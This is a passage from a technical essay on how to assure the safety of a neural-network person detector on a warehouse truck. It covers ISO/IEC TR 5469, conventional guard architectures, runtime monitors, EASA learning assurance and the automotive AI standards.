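Simulation lets developers test situations that would be too dangerous to stage, such as driving a truck towards thousands of crouching workers, and vary conditions one at a time. It also removes labelling errors, because the program sets each person's position in the scene. Developers can also inject faults, for example by corrupting individual network parameters to imitate a memory error. TR 5469 cites research in which deep networks were fairly insensitive to such errors.

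Simulated test results count as evidence only if the simulator is trustworthy, and TR 5469 sets out four attributes for developers to assess. Fitness for purpose means the simulator models the conditions that matter for the test. If the truck never works in the dark, developers don't have to validate the camera model for darkness, but the simulation does need to include glare and pallets that hide people. Capability is the extent to which simulated tests reveal faults. Developers could, for example, train a network on data without crouching people and check whether the simulated tests reveal the resulting fault.

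Correctness concerns the simulator's own data and algorithms. Developers check the code and calculations, and analyse how sensitive the results are to changes in the inputs, so that the simulator does not behave unrealistically in cases they never compared with reality. Accuracy means agreement with the real world. Developers can compare the models of the camera, the surroundings and the truck with measurements separately, then test the models together.

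The detector's results in simulation have to match its results on real images case by case. Suppose testers photograph a crouching mannequin in 200 positions and recreate each one in the simulator. If the detector misses the mannequin in 20 photographs and 20 simulated images, but in different positions, the totals match even though the simulator has failed to reproduce whatever causes the misses.

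TR 5469 also mentions people's inability to tell a rendered scene from a real one as possible evidence of realism. This evidence is weak when the scenes are used to test a neural network, because a scene that looks real to people may still differ from a real one in small ways that change the network's output. Comparing the network's outputs on matched real and simulated images gives more direct evidence.

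Physical tests provide the real-world data for that comparison. They also reveal effects that are hard to simulate, such as hardware delays in feedback loops, an example given by Egawa and Mariani. If a hot computer took 0.9 seconds to react instead of 0.5, the truck's stopping distance would rise from 1.88 to about 2.48 metres, just under the required limit of 2.5 metres. A simulator with a fixed reaction time would not show this increase.

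The two halves of the safety function need different amounts of testing. According to TR 5469, engineers repeat an on-site stopping test several times to show that the relevant values stay within a limit. Testing how well a network detects people requires a large database, whose size depends on the target failure rate and the confidence required. Trials in the real warehouse can also reveal hazards that the analysis missed. If someone sits down on an empty pallet to eat lunch during a trial, for example, engineers add that posture to the hazard analysis, the table of conditions and the simulator.

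### Which software techniques carry over

Annex A of TR 5469 comments on how far each software technique in part 3 of IEC 61508 applies to AI. The annex formally covers class I elements, such as the libraries the network runs on, but many of its comments also concern the network itself. The following table groups some of these comments.

| Result for a neural network | Techniques | Use in the truck's detector |
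|---|---|---|
| Carry over | Error-detecting codes, guaranteed maximum cycle time, stress testing, configuration management | A code reveals a corrupted parameter file, and a time limit keeps the reaction within half a second |
| Need adapting | Fault detection, failure analysis, probabilistic testing, complexity limits | Fault detection includes checks for unfamiliar images, and failure analysis includes the data |
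| Very difficult for the network itself | Coding standards, restricted programming languages, formal proof of the whole system | Engineers apply coding rules to the libraries and rely on other evidence for the parameters |
| Not appropriate, according to the annex | Stateless design | None |

Some adaptations change what a technique measures. A limit on software complexity usually restricts a program's size and branching, but a network has few branches, so the annex suggests limiting the number of nodes, connections or layers. Graceful degradation means falling back to a reduced function when part of a system fails. For a network, the trigger becomes a drop in output certainty, which could make the truck slow down. This helps only if errors come with low certainty, and TR 5469 notes elsewhere that networks often give wrong answers with high confidence.

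The annex also treats requirements tracing as only partly transferable, because it is difficult to specify what counts as a person. As a partial solution, it points to existing standards for safety sensors, which break person detection into measurable functions. For example, a certain number of pixels must return a value within a stated tolerance. Such a requirement applies whatever technology produces the value, but it suits a network that estimates distances much better than one that decides whether a shape is a person.

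Many rows read "applicable to AI technology elements as well", which is sometimes too generous. It is too generous for equivalence class testing, in which a tester divides the inputs into groups and tries a few from each. The method relies on the program treating all members of a group alike. For the detector, a tester might define "crouching workers in grey jackets" as a group, but the network may handle two of them quite differently. The technique therefore depends on a good result from the stability check.

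The annex's judgment that stateless design is inappropriate is also doubtful. A stateless program keeps no memory of earlier inputs, and a typical image network that processes each picture separately already works this way. The annex gives no reason for its judgment. Its tables are useful as a first list for planning, but an assessor needs a reason for each row that the truck's maker relies on.

### Companion standards for data and testing

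TR 5469 refers readers to other documents for much of the detail. The ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality was still in preparation when TR 5469 appeared in January 2024, but its five main parts are now available. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 5259-1:2025* (2025) is the European adoption of the part on terminology and examples. Part 2, from November 2024, defines measures of data quality, and Part 4, also from 2024, covers the data quality process, including how an organisation labels its training data. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML) — Part 5* (2025) covers oversight by management.

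ISO/IEC 5259-2 is the most useful part for the truck's test set. Its characteristics include completeness, balance, diversity and representativeness, which give the developers and the assessor a shared vocabulary for the four questions. These characteristics can conflict. In the ordinary sense of the words, a balanced test set has as many crouching people as standing ones, while a representative set has only the small proportion found in the warehouse, so the developers have to choose between them or keep two sets.

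These standards apply to analytics and machine learning in general, so they do not specify how good the data must be for a safety function. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML) — Part 3* (2024) sets requirements for managing data quality but does not define detailed methods or metrics. The non-binding *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) states that the required quality depends on the purpose. For high-risk uses, it recommends particular care over the data's origin, representativeness and bias.

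For test methods, TR 5469 relies mainly on TR 29119-11, a technical report by ISO/IEC (2020) that describes combinatorial, back-to-back and metamorphic testing, along with measures of how much of a network the tests activate. The newer *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, 2025) applies the general software testing standards to AI and includes separate groups of tests for data quality and for models. Testers select techniques based on the risks of the system and its development. Other parts of the series cover verification and validation analysis, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and AI systems that generate text from prompts.

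According to ISO/IEC, TS 42119-2 contains requirements as well as guidance, so an assessor can check a test plan against it, which TR 5469 does not allow. It makes two standards binding, which cover test processes and test documentation. A maker that follows them can show that it planned, ran and recorded its tests properly, but it still has to derive the permitted number of missed crouching workers from the truck's hazard analysis.

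## The view that conventional protection should carry the safety

A maker who cannot show how many crouching workers the detector misses can still try to make the truck acceptable by relying on a simple device to stop it. If engineers can verify by ordinary means that the device will always stop the truck in time, nobody needs to prove anything about the network. A poor network would make the truck slow or jerky, but it would not put anyone in the aisle at greater risk.

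Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that engineers can vouch for a critical component only if they understand its behaviour almost completely, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would trust the learned parts as little as possible and surround them with simpler guard systems, some of them conventionally engineered. In a geofence, for example, conventional code compares a vehicle's position with a fixed boundary and intervenes at the edge, whatever the learned controller outputs. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call this approach "safe use of AI". They contrast it with "safe AI", the attempt to make the model itself trustworthy, which they think "typically provides little credible assurance".

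Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a British power station. It is the main example in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012). The station's primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so the system was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. A second, hard-wired system has far fewer functions, and either system can shut down the reactor.

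Clause 10 of TR 5469 applies this kind of design to AI. It describes three architectures that developers can use alone or together: a conventional back-up with a switch, a supervisor that restricts actions to a safe set, and several learned components that vote.

### A back-up and a switch

In the first architecture, the learned component is in control during normal operation. When a monitor detects signs of danger, a switch hands control to a back-up designed without AI. The back-up can be a simpler controller, or it can just cut the power.

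On the truck, the camera system could set the speed, with a certified laser scanner and the brakes as the back-up. The switching logic takes only a few lines:

1. While the scanner's zone is empty, the truck follows the camera system's speed command.
2. When anything enters the zone, the switch cuts the drive and applies the brakes, whatever the camera system outputs.
3. If the scanner loses power or fails its self-test, the switch does the same.
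4. The truck restarts only after the zone has stayed empty for two seconds.

The network has no connection to the switch, so it cannot prevent the stop. But the switch also has to act early enough. For moving systems, TR 5469 notes that the safe state must still be reachable when the switch operates. The distance the truck needs is

speed × (detection time + response time) + speed² / (2 × braking rate).

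If the scanner takes 0.2 seconds to detect an object and the switch and brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond, the truck's reaction time is the usual half second, and it still needs 1.88 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second. With a 2.5-metre zone, it would stop in time with a total delay of up to 0.92 seconds, provided the person stands still. Someone walking towards the truck at 1 metre per second would cover 2 metres before it stopped, so the zone would have to be about 3.9 metres long.

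The result changes if the switch depends on a program that monitors the network's output instead of the aisle. If that program needs 15 camera frames, or 0.75 seconds, to detect that the network has stopped detecting a person, the total delay is 1.05 seconds. The truck then needs 2.7 metres to stop, so it hits a person standing 2.5 metres away.

TR 5469 allows AI in the detection mechanism if developers justify its independence from the network it monitors. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter in its worked example, which excludes machine learning from the guards because it could make their behaviour unverifiable.

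### A supervisor that limits the truck's actions

A supervisor, sometimes called a safety cage, continuously calculates which actions are safe and blocks the rest, even when there is no fault. It is hard to set limits that still leave the learned component something useful to do. If the supervisor held the truck to 1 metre per second everywhere, the truck would behave much the same with or without a camera. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can make a learned component mimic the limiter.

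A better limit depends on the free distance ahead of the truck. With the same reaction time and braking rate as before, the highest speed from which the truck can stop within that distance is as follows.

| Free distance measured by the scanner | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 1 metre | 1 metre per second |
| 3 metres | 2 metres per second |
| 6 metres | 3 metres per second |
| 10 metres | 4 metres per second |

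The camera system can set any speed up to the limit, so it can, for instance, slow early for a person but not for a carton. Control engineers generalise this with barrier functions, which define a set of states that the system can't leave as long as the supervisor enforces the limits. Engineers have to calculate the limits for the worst case, here a full load on a wet floor, so the limits are usually more cautious than necessary.

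*Towards Online Safety Corrections for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (2024) measured how much such caution reduced the performance of a robot arm carrying an object past an obstacle. The learned policy alone always reached its target, but it collided in 32 percent of runs even in the easiest setting. Adding a corrective layer reduced collisions in the hardest setting to zero, but it also reduced the success rate from 100 to 83 percent.

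The same trade-off appeared in an industrial project. In work for Hitachi between August 2024 and March 2025, the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS built what it calls an AI Safety Envelope around a learned motion planner. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) presents the envelope as an implementation of the architectural measures in TR 5469. A simulated robot arm had to move a workpiece while a worker entered its space in various ways. The engineers listed the ways the AI could fail, chose protective, monitoring and checking measures against them, and ran 10,000 simulated scenarios. Every measure raised the share of scenarios that ended safely, and using all of them together raised it most. The envelope also intervened in some scenarios that the planner would have completed safely alone. Fraunhofer IKS judged the lost productivity acceptable,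 but its project description gives no rates, so readers cannot tell how close the arm came to any integrity level.

### Why a second network adds less than expected

The third architecture relies on redundancy. Two networks could monitor the truck's path, and the truck would brake if either one output "person". If each network misses 1 person in 1,000 and the misses are independent, the probability that both miss the same person is 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in 1,000,000.

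If a tenth of each network's misses have a common cause, such as glare, that defeats both at once, these shared misses occur with a probability of 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the rate if all misses were independent. The other misses coincide less than once in a million and barely affect the total. A third network with the same weakness would leave the result at about 1 in 10,000.

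Networks can fail together even without a common flaw. Littlewood and Rushby explain that some demands are harder than others, so a failure of one channel is a sign that the other is facing a hard case too. Suppose that 1 percent of the truck's encounters with people are hard, and that each network misses a tenth of the people in those encounters and nobody in the rest. Each network then misses 1 person in 1,000 overall. Although neither network affects the other, both miss the person in 1 of every 100 hard encounters, or 1 in 10,000 encounters overall.

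Experiments with conventional software support this reasoning. Littlewood and Rushby cite studies in which programs written separately for the same task did not fail independently. They do not dismiss diversity, since Airbus flight controls use it and have a very good record. But nobody can calculate the benefit for a particular system by multiplying failure rates. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, likewise say that how much diversity helps depends mainly on the correlation between failures.

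Developers can try to reduce the correlation by using different teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors, as TR 5469 suggests. A different sensor is probably the most useful for the truck, since glare can hide a worker from two cameras while a laser still measures the distance. The report also suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common cause of failure. This would be hard to show, because a simulator can reveal only the causes that its developers modelled.

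The arithmetic is more favourable when one channel is simple enough that it may have no dangerous faults. Littlewood and Rushby prove that the probability of both channels failing on a demand is at most *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>, where *p*<sub>A</sub> is the probability that the complex channel fails on that demand and *p*<sub>B</sub> is the probability that the simple channel contains any dangerous fault. The two can be multiplied because knowing whether the simple channel has such a fault doesn't help predict when the complex channel will fail. The bound is cautious because it assumes that a faulty simple channel fails every time the complex one does. If both values are 1 in 1,000, the bound is 1 in 1,000,000.

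The same formula shows how reliable the guard must be under the conventional view. If the maker claims nothing about the network, *p*<sub>A</sub> is 1 and the bound is *p*<sub>B</sub>. The whole claim then depends on the scanner, and the maker must add random hardware failures and faults in anything the channels share, such as the brakes. For the worker leaning out above the scanner's plane, *p*<sub>B</sub> is 1 and the bound is *p*<sub>A</sub>, the network's own miss rate.

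### Monitors that watch the network

For hazards that the scanner can't detect, the maker might add a runtime monitor, a separate function that checks the network during operation and triggers a safe response if it detects a problem. Many monitors check for inputs unlike the training data or unusual values inside the network. Recent tests suggest these monitors are still far from being able to replace a scanner.

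Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude, another compared image properties such as brightness with those of the training images, and the third examined values just before the network's output. The network was wrong on 20.2 percent of the 2,212 synthetic test images. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, trained a monitor to predict when a car's laser-based detector had missed a road user and tested it on 6,019 frames, 918 of which contained a miss.

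Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, instead used a written rule requiring that a pedestrian within 30 metres be detected, with confidence above 0.8, in at least 90 percent of frames. They ran 100 ordinary and 100 difficult scenarios in a driving simulator.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dario and colleagues, all three monitors | 48% of images with an error | 39% of correct images |
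| Yatbaz and colleagues, sensitive setting | 95% of frames with a miss | 75.9% of frames without one |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, less sensitive setting | 50% of frames with a miss | 23.9% of frames without one |
| Yang and Wang | 29 of 31 failed runs | None in 100 ordinary runs |

The rule-based monitor seems much better, but its test was easier. Yang and Wang counted a run as failed when the detector's output broke the same safety requirement they had used to build the monitor. In both failures the monitor missed, the detector had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, which the rule did not cover. Because the test included only 100 ordinary runs, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6 percent. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

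*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) is the study closest to the truck's task. It describes a monitor that compares a person detector's internal values with those of a general-purpose vision network, and rejects images in which the detector has probably missed someone. On 2,693 everyday photographs, the detector alone found 64.3 percent of the people. With the monitor set to a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the detector found 84.5 percent of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. That is a large gain, but the detector still missed about one person in six in those images.

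Zimmermann and colleagues also tried three standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. With these, the detector found only 65.1 to 65.5 percent of the people in accepted images, hardly more than with no monitor. These methods flag unfamiliar images rather than difficult ones, and a detector can miss people even in photographs that closely resemble its training data.

Even a false alarm rate of 5 percent would be too high if every alarm stopped the truck, because at 20 pictures a second it would produce one false alarm per second on average. The maker could require several alarms in a row before braking, but each extra picture would use up part of the 0.92 seconds available. This kind of monitor is better suited to slowing the truck as an additional precaution.

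### When a simple device is not enough

The main objection to the conventional view is that it works only where a simple device can tell what is safe. In a warehouse aisle, the scanner can stop the truck for any object in its zone. In an outdoor yard, the same rule would stop the truck for weeds and blown packaging, and a scanner that cannot tell these from a child could not safely ignore them. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that perception is difficult without AI, so the guard may itself need AI. They want such guards to be diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor. Somebody then has to prove something about the guard's network, which is the problem the guard was meant to avoid.

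Stopping can also be dangerous. A truck that brakes hard may shed its load, and one that halts across a fire exit may block people's escape. Littlewood and Rushby describe a serious case on American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, when a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered an automatic reset. But the aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast. The reset blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified, so more verification against its specification would not have helped.

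Cautious limits also reduce availability. If the scanner stops the truck for harmless objects 30 times an hour and each stop lasts 10 seconds, the truck loses about 8 percent of its working time. That loss gives the operator a reason to shrink the zone or switch to a truck with less cautious limits.

Defenders of conventional protection reply that engineers should narrow the operating conditions until a simple device is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a vehicle on a dedicated track, which needs far less perception than one on an open road. Where a guard does need learned perception, they propose limiting the trust placed in it, for instance by dividing the operational design domain into small "micro-ODDs". The warehouse operator could keep the floor clear, lower the speed limit near blind corners and mark places where the truck can stop without blocking an exit. These measures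 would make the scanner's simple rule safer and less disruptive.

The reply is persuasive for a warehouse, where one operator controls the floor, the shelves and the staff, but much weaker for a public road, where nobody has that control. Even in the warehouse, narrowing the conditions replaces evidence about the network with evidence that people keep to the conditions. To protect the worker leaning out from a shelf, the operator can ban picking from shelves while trucks are running, or the maker can fit another scanner higher up. If neither is practical, the stop depends on the camera, and the maker still needs evidence about the network.

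## The view that a controlled development process earns acceptance

If the truck relies on the camera alone to stop, somebody has to vouch for the network itself. Many engineers in aviation and the car industry would do this much as they already do for ordinary software. Aviation authorities accept a flight-control program because its makers wrote down the requirements, traced the code to them, had independent people check the work and kept a record of every version, not because of a measured failure rate. Supporters argue that a trained network can earn acceptance on the same grounds if developers control data and training with the same discipline.

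Supporters of this view concede that the traditional development process cannot be applied unchanged to machine learning, because nobody can trace a network's parameters to requirements as they would trace code. A joint AI committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, made this point to American regulators in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

Developers therefore have to control what they still choose, such as the images, labels and training settings. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) explains why in a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, stating that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

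### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA calls its version of this discipline learning assurance. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, describes it as the equivalent of development assurance for traditional software. EASA set it out in a concept paper first issued in December 2021. The second issue, from March 2024, is 283 pages long.

Developers start by describing two sets of operating conditions, one for the whole system and one for the learned component. For the truck, the system's conditions might include "floor dry or wet". The engineers responsible for the brakes take this to be about grip, but a wet floor also reflects every lamp, so each one appears twice in the camera image. Someone has to translate the system's conditions into conditions for the component, and Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for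 AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA provides only limited guidance on how to do it.

The conditions lead to requirements on the data. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for its *Navigating the Runway*, that the data sets must accurately represent the conditions of use, be independent of one another and be traceable. These requirements resemble the data questions in ISO/IEC TR 5469. The concept paper also puts the learning under configuration management, which means recording exactly which version of everything went into a product. If the truck's developers removed 40 blurred images, they would create a new version of the data set, and a network trained on the old version would remain linked to that version.

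In the next step, training, developers choose the network's design, the loss function and the measures of success, train the network, and then verify the result on data not used in training. The choices need to come before the verification. If the truck's team trained fifty networks and kept the one with the best score on the test images, that score would overstate the network's performance, because some of its lead over the others would be luck.

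The developers then have to move the network from their workstation to the truck. A workstation typically stores each parameter in 32 bits, while a small onboard computer may use 8 to run faster, and the rounding can change the output. Suppose the truck brakes when the network's score for "person" reaches 0.5. A kneeling worker who scored 0.51 on the workstation could score 0.49 on the truck. EASA's earlier concept paper therefore separates the trained model from the "inference model" that runs on the target hardware, and includes a verification step for each. Verifying the inference model gives stronger evidence than a certificate for the conversion program, because it checks the network that will control the brakes.

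Finally, the developers independently verify the data and the learning, and check that the component meets the system requirements assigned to it. EASA draws the sequence as a W, which adds the learning process to the usual V-shaped diagram of design and testing. MLEAP, a two-year research project for EASA, looked for practical methods for carrying out these steps, including ways to judge whether a data set is complete and representative.

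### What the aviation rules would cover

The concept paper is guidance. EASA followed it with its first proposed rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA says the proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act and should maintain aviation's current level of safety.

EASA classifies AI by how much it leaves to people. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 AI is advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA's proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The proposal also limits how critical the AI's function may be at first and forbids learning during operation.

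The second issue of EASA's concept paper discusses examples such as a camera system that guides landings, an automatic taxiing system developed with Boeing, and software that looks for damage in X-ray images. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, adds the detection of obstacles on a drone's delivery pad, a task close to the truck's. But nobody watches the truck as it drives, so its detector would count as Level 3, which the proposal does not cover. Only the third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released in June for ten weeks of comment, explores that level.

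Comments on the NPA closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal in September as awaiting responses to the comments. EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026, which is to fit the general requirements into the rules for each branch of aviation.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to the direction of the work. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand, are unsuitable for safety-critical use, and that labelling a system as AI should not excuse understanding it less well. Applied strictly, this would rule out nearly every neural network, however carefully it was developed. EASA responds by asking for explanations that let operators understand a system's limits and intervene, which is a weaker requirement than understanding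 its processing.

The joint committee's standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, is meant to supply the detailed engineering practice but has not yet been published. In August 2025 the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The reports with supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027, so early users will have to work without them.

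Its first edition covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, in functions up to development assurance level C. Aviation grades functions from A, where a failure could cause a crash, to E, where it would not affect safety. A function belongs at C if its failure would make the crew's work much harder or cause minor injuries, and at B if it could kill a few people. The grades don't apply directly to a warehouse, but a detector whose failure can kill a worker looks more like B than C. Experts in this process do not yet offer it for a function like the truck's.

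### How three car standards divide the work

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles – Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which it can issue faster than a full standard. It complements two older standards, and the division between them depends on what causes a car to behave dangerously.

| Why a car misses a pedestrian | Main document |
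|---|---|
| A memory fault corrupts the camera image | ISO 26262, on malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems |
| Low sun blinds a camera that is working as designed | ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality |
| The network never learned to recognise people in hooded coats | ISO/PAS 8800, with the other two |

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that, within an AI system, ordinary code that prepares the network's input stays under ISO 26262, while the trained model and the system as a whole come under ISO/PAS 8800.

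A car maker that uses only one of the three can overlook a hazard. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), who work at the chip maker Qualcomm, give an example from the company in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. A car lets its driver take their hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. On a similar road running beside a motorway, the perception software wrongly places the car on the motorway and offers hands-free driving.

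ISO 26262 grades such a hazard by severity, by how often the situation arises and by how easily the driver can control it. Here the injuries could be severe, but the situation is rare and drivers can normally cope, so the hazard gets the lowest grade, "QM", which carries no special safety requirements. Under ISO 21448, how often the situation arises does not affect whether a hazard needs more work. Any hazard that could injure someone and that the driver might fail to control needs an assessment of the remaining risk. The same software is therefore exempt under ISO 26262 but needs further analysis under ISO 21448.

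### From a safety requirement to data and model

ISO/PAS 8800 organises the work as a lifecycle. Developers start a safety argument and define the AI system's safety requirements, then manage the data, build the model, verify and validate it, and monitor it in use. The data set has its own lifecycle, which includes requirements, design, safety analysis and maintenance.

Every AI safety requirement needs a link to the data requirements that serve it, and reviewers must be able to follow that link in both directions. On the truck, "detect any person in the path at 2.5 metres" might lead to a limit on missed crouching workers, which might lead to a data requirement for 300 different people crouching at measured distances in each kind of light. In the other direction, a reviewer who finds a folder of images of people sitting on pallets can ask which requirement it serves. If it serves none, either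 the images are surplus or somebody forgot a requirement.

Sometimes developers can't meet a requirement, for instance because they can't find enough suitable data. The problem then goes back to the engineers responsible for the whole system. Skoglund and colleagues list remedies including narrower operating conditions, a different kind of sensor and redundancy.

Abbaspour and colleagues apply these steps to the hands-off feature. They start from a requirement that the car use diverse sensing to confirm it is inside its permitted area, and derive nine numerical requirements. Accuracy must fall by less than 1 percent when the satellite position is off by 5 metres, and must differ by no more than 2 percent between urban, suburban and rural areas. If the software's confidence that the car is inside the area drops below 0.80, the car must begin to hand control back within 100 milliseconds.

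They offer the list as a proof of concept, and one of its requirements shows how easily a numerical threshold can look stricter than it is. The system must classify at least 99 percent of cases correctly and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, so 99 percent accuracy would allow 1,800 errors, which is 1,800 times the second limit. A developer who tested only the percentage could therefore accept a detector that falls far short of the full requirement.

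The example also contains no estimate of how often a false classification leads to an undesired event, so its numbers cannot yet be linked to a tolerable risk. Its target is one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 kilometres per hour, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so the target holds only if no more than one false classification in a thousand leads to an undesired event.

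### A battery gauge as a worked case

Skoglund and colleagues, of the Swedish research institute RISE, applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together to a network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. The function has no camera or radar, so they did not need ISO 21448. The dangerous error is an estimate that is too low. If the network estimates that a full battery is half empty, the charger keeps charging, and the battery can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

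Their design places a simple monitor without AI beside the network. The monitor, which falls under ISO 26262, reads the battery's voltage and temperature and can block the network's output. It can't catch every way the network might fail, so safety depends on both.

To divide that responsibility, the researchers took the sensor failures that ISO 26262 lists: readings out of range, offset by a constant amount, stuck at a plausible value, or oscillating. They assigned each countermeasure to the monitor or the network. Three tasks remained for the AI side:

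- detect abnormal behaviour during operation, such as an output that is stuck or oscillates
- run test patterns with known answers, to reveal stuck or offset outputs
- respond properly when an input is out of range

They then ran experiments relevant to the test patterns, using a ready-made network that predicts a battery's charge from 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature. They corrupted the readings by fixing a single bit at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge of the battery. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. With a bit fixed at 0, the temperature input changed most but affected the output least, so an engineer who ranked the inputs by the size of the disturbance would have protected the wrong one.

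The effect also depended on how full the battery was. Forcing one bit of the voltage to 1 did nothing while the battery was fairly full, but caused large errors below about 44 percent charge. The software scales each reading to between 0 and 1, and the computer stores any value from 0.5 upward with this bit already at 1. When the scaled voltage falls to 0.4, however, the fault changes it to 1.6. A test on a well-charged battery would therefore not have revealed the fault.

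An input of 1.6 is also impossible on a scale that ends at 1, so one line of conventional code could catch it. This supports the researchers' conclusion that a monitor should check the inputs. It is much weaker evidence about errors that come from training, which are the reason for having ISO/PAS 8800. The researchers trained the network on only six discharge cycles and no charging cycles, although the hazard arises during charging. They expect the results to be illustrative for charging too.

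The study also sets no limit on the estimate's error, such as five percentage points, so an assessor has no figure against which to judge the reported errors and accept or reject the gauge. The researchers left the effectiveness of the monitor for future work. The case is useful for showing who should be responsible for what, but it stops before the acceptance decision.

### Principles without limits

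The battery gauge illustrates a wider complaint about these standards. 王 (2026) reports in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* that current international standards on automotive AI safety contain only general principles and guidance, without detailed rules for automated driving. In September 2026, China's standards authority approved an international project to supply these rules. Experts from China and the United States lead it jointly, with others from Germany, France and Japan.

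Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said the aim was to set quantitative indicators for AI safety and measures to control risk from analysis and testing through to operation. Li put the permitted failure rate for automated driving at one incident per 10,000 operating hours. The standard would divide this rate among AI subsystems and driving situations.

Suppose a system may fail 100 times in a million hours, and its ten subsystems receive equal shares, so that the pedestrian detector may fail ten times. Rain at night makes up 2 percent of those hours, or 20,000, but the planners allot it half of the detector's ten failures because detection is so difficult then. The detector may then fail once in 4,000 hours of rain at night and once in 196,000 hours of other conditions. A test team can work with figures like these, though simple addition assumes that the subsystems'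 failures never combine into something worse.

One incident per 10,000 hours is a surprisingly loose limit, a hundred times the rate of dangerous failures that SIL 2 allows the truck. The comparison may be unfair, because the report does not define "incident", which could include failures that endanger nobody. At an average of 50 kilometres per hour, the limit comes to one incident per 500,000 kilometres, about twice the rate in Abbaspour and colleagues' example. The project has just begun, so for now car makers have to choose their own limits and defend them.

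### Whether following the process prevents dangerous failures

The best evidence for the process view would compare dangerous failures in systems developed under such a standard with those in similar systems developed without one. No long record of this kind can exist yet, because ED-324 is still a draft and ISO/PAS 8800 is two years old.

Ordinary software, which supporters can cite as a precedent, is a weaker analogy than it looks. The IEC 61508 convention of crediting carefully developed software with a low failure rate grew out of experience with programs that reviewers could read. Even with a perfect record of a training run, a reviewer can't tell what the network will do with a worker in a hooded coat.

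The process guards against known mistakes, such as test images that leak into the training set or a model conversion that changes the outputs. It helps less when the developers' list of conditions omits a posture, such as sitting on a pallet. Two teams could follow every step and pass their own tests even if only one had considered that posture, and an assessor could not tell from compliance alone which team's truck to refuse.

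Defenders answer that they don't rely on the process alone. Under the draft that SAE International and EUROCAE presented, developers still carry out a hazard assessment of the whole system and may not use the standard if the result is above level C. The ban on learning in service and the stricter objectives for more serious functions limit the damage a hidden flaw can do. The committee also calls its approach performance-based and describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

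Abbaspour and colleagues make a similar case for cars. Developers give each requirement a metric, measure it across a wide range of test situations and use the results to estimate the remaining risk. If this risk exceeds the target, they tighten the requirements, for instance by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, and test again.

This is a good answer, but it changes the claim. Acceptance now depends on the measured risk, and the process gives reason to trust the measurement. The process still contributes a lot, because a miss rate of one in a thousand is weak evidence if the truck's developers chose the network by its score on the same images, or measured the rate before converting the network to 8 bits. A maker who has ruled out such errors can defend the figure, but still has to persuade an assessor that it is low enough for a warehouse where people work.

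## The view that acceptance should rest on an argued safety case

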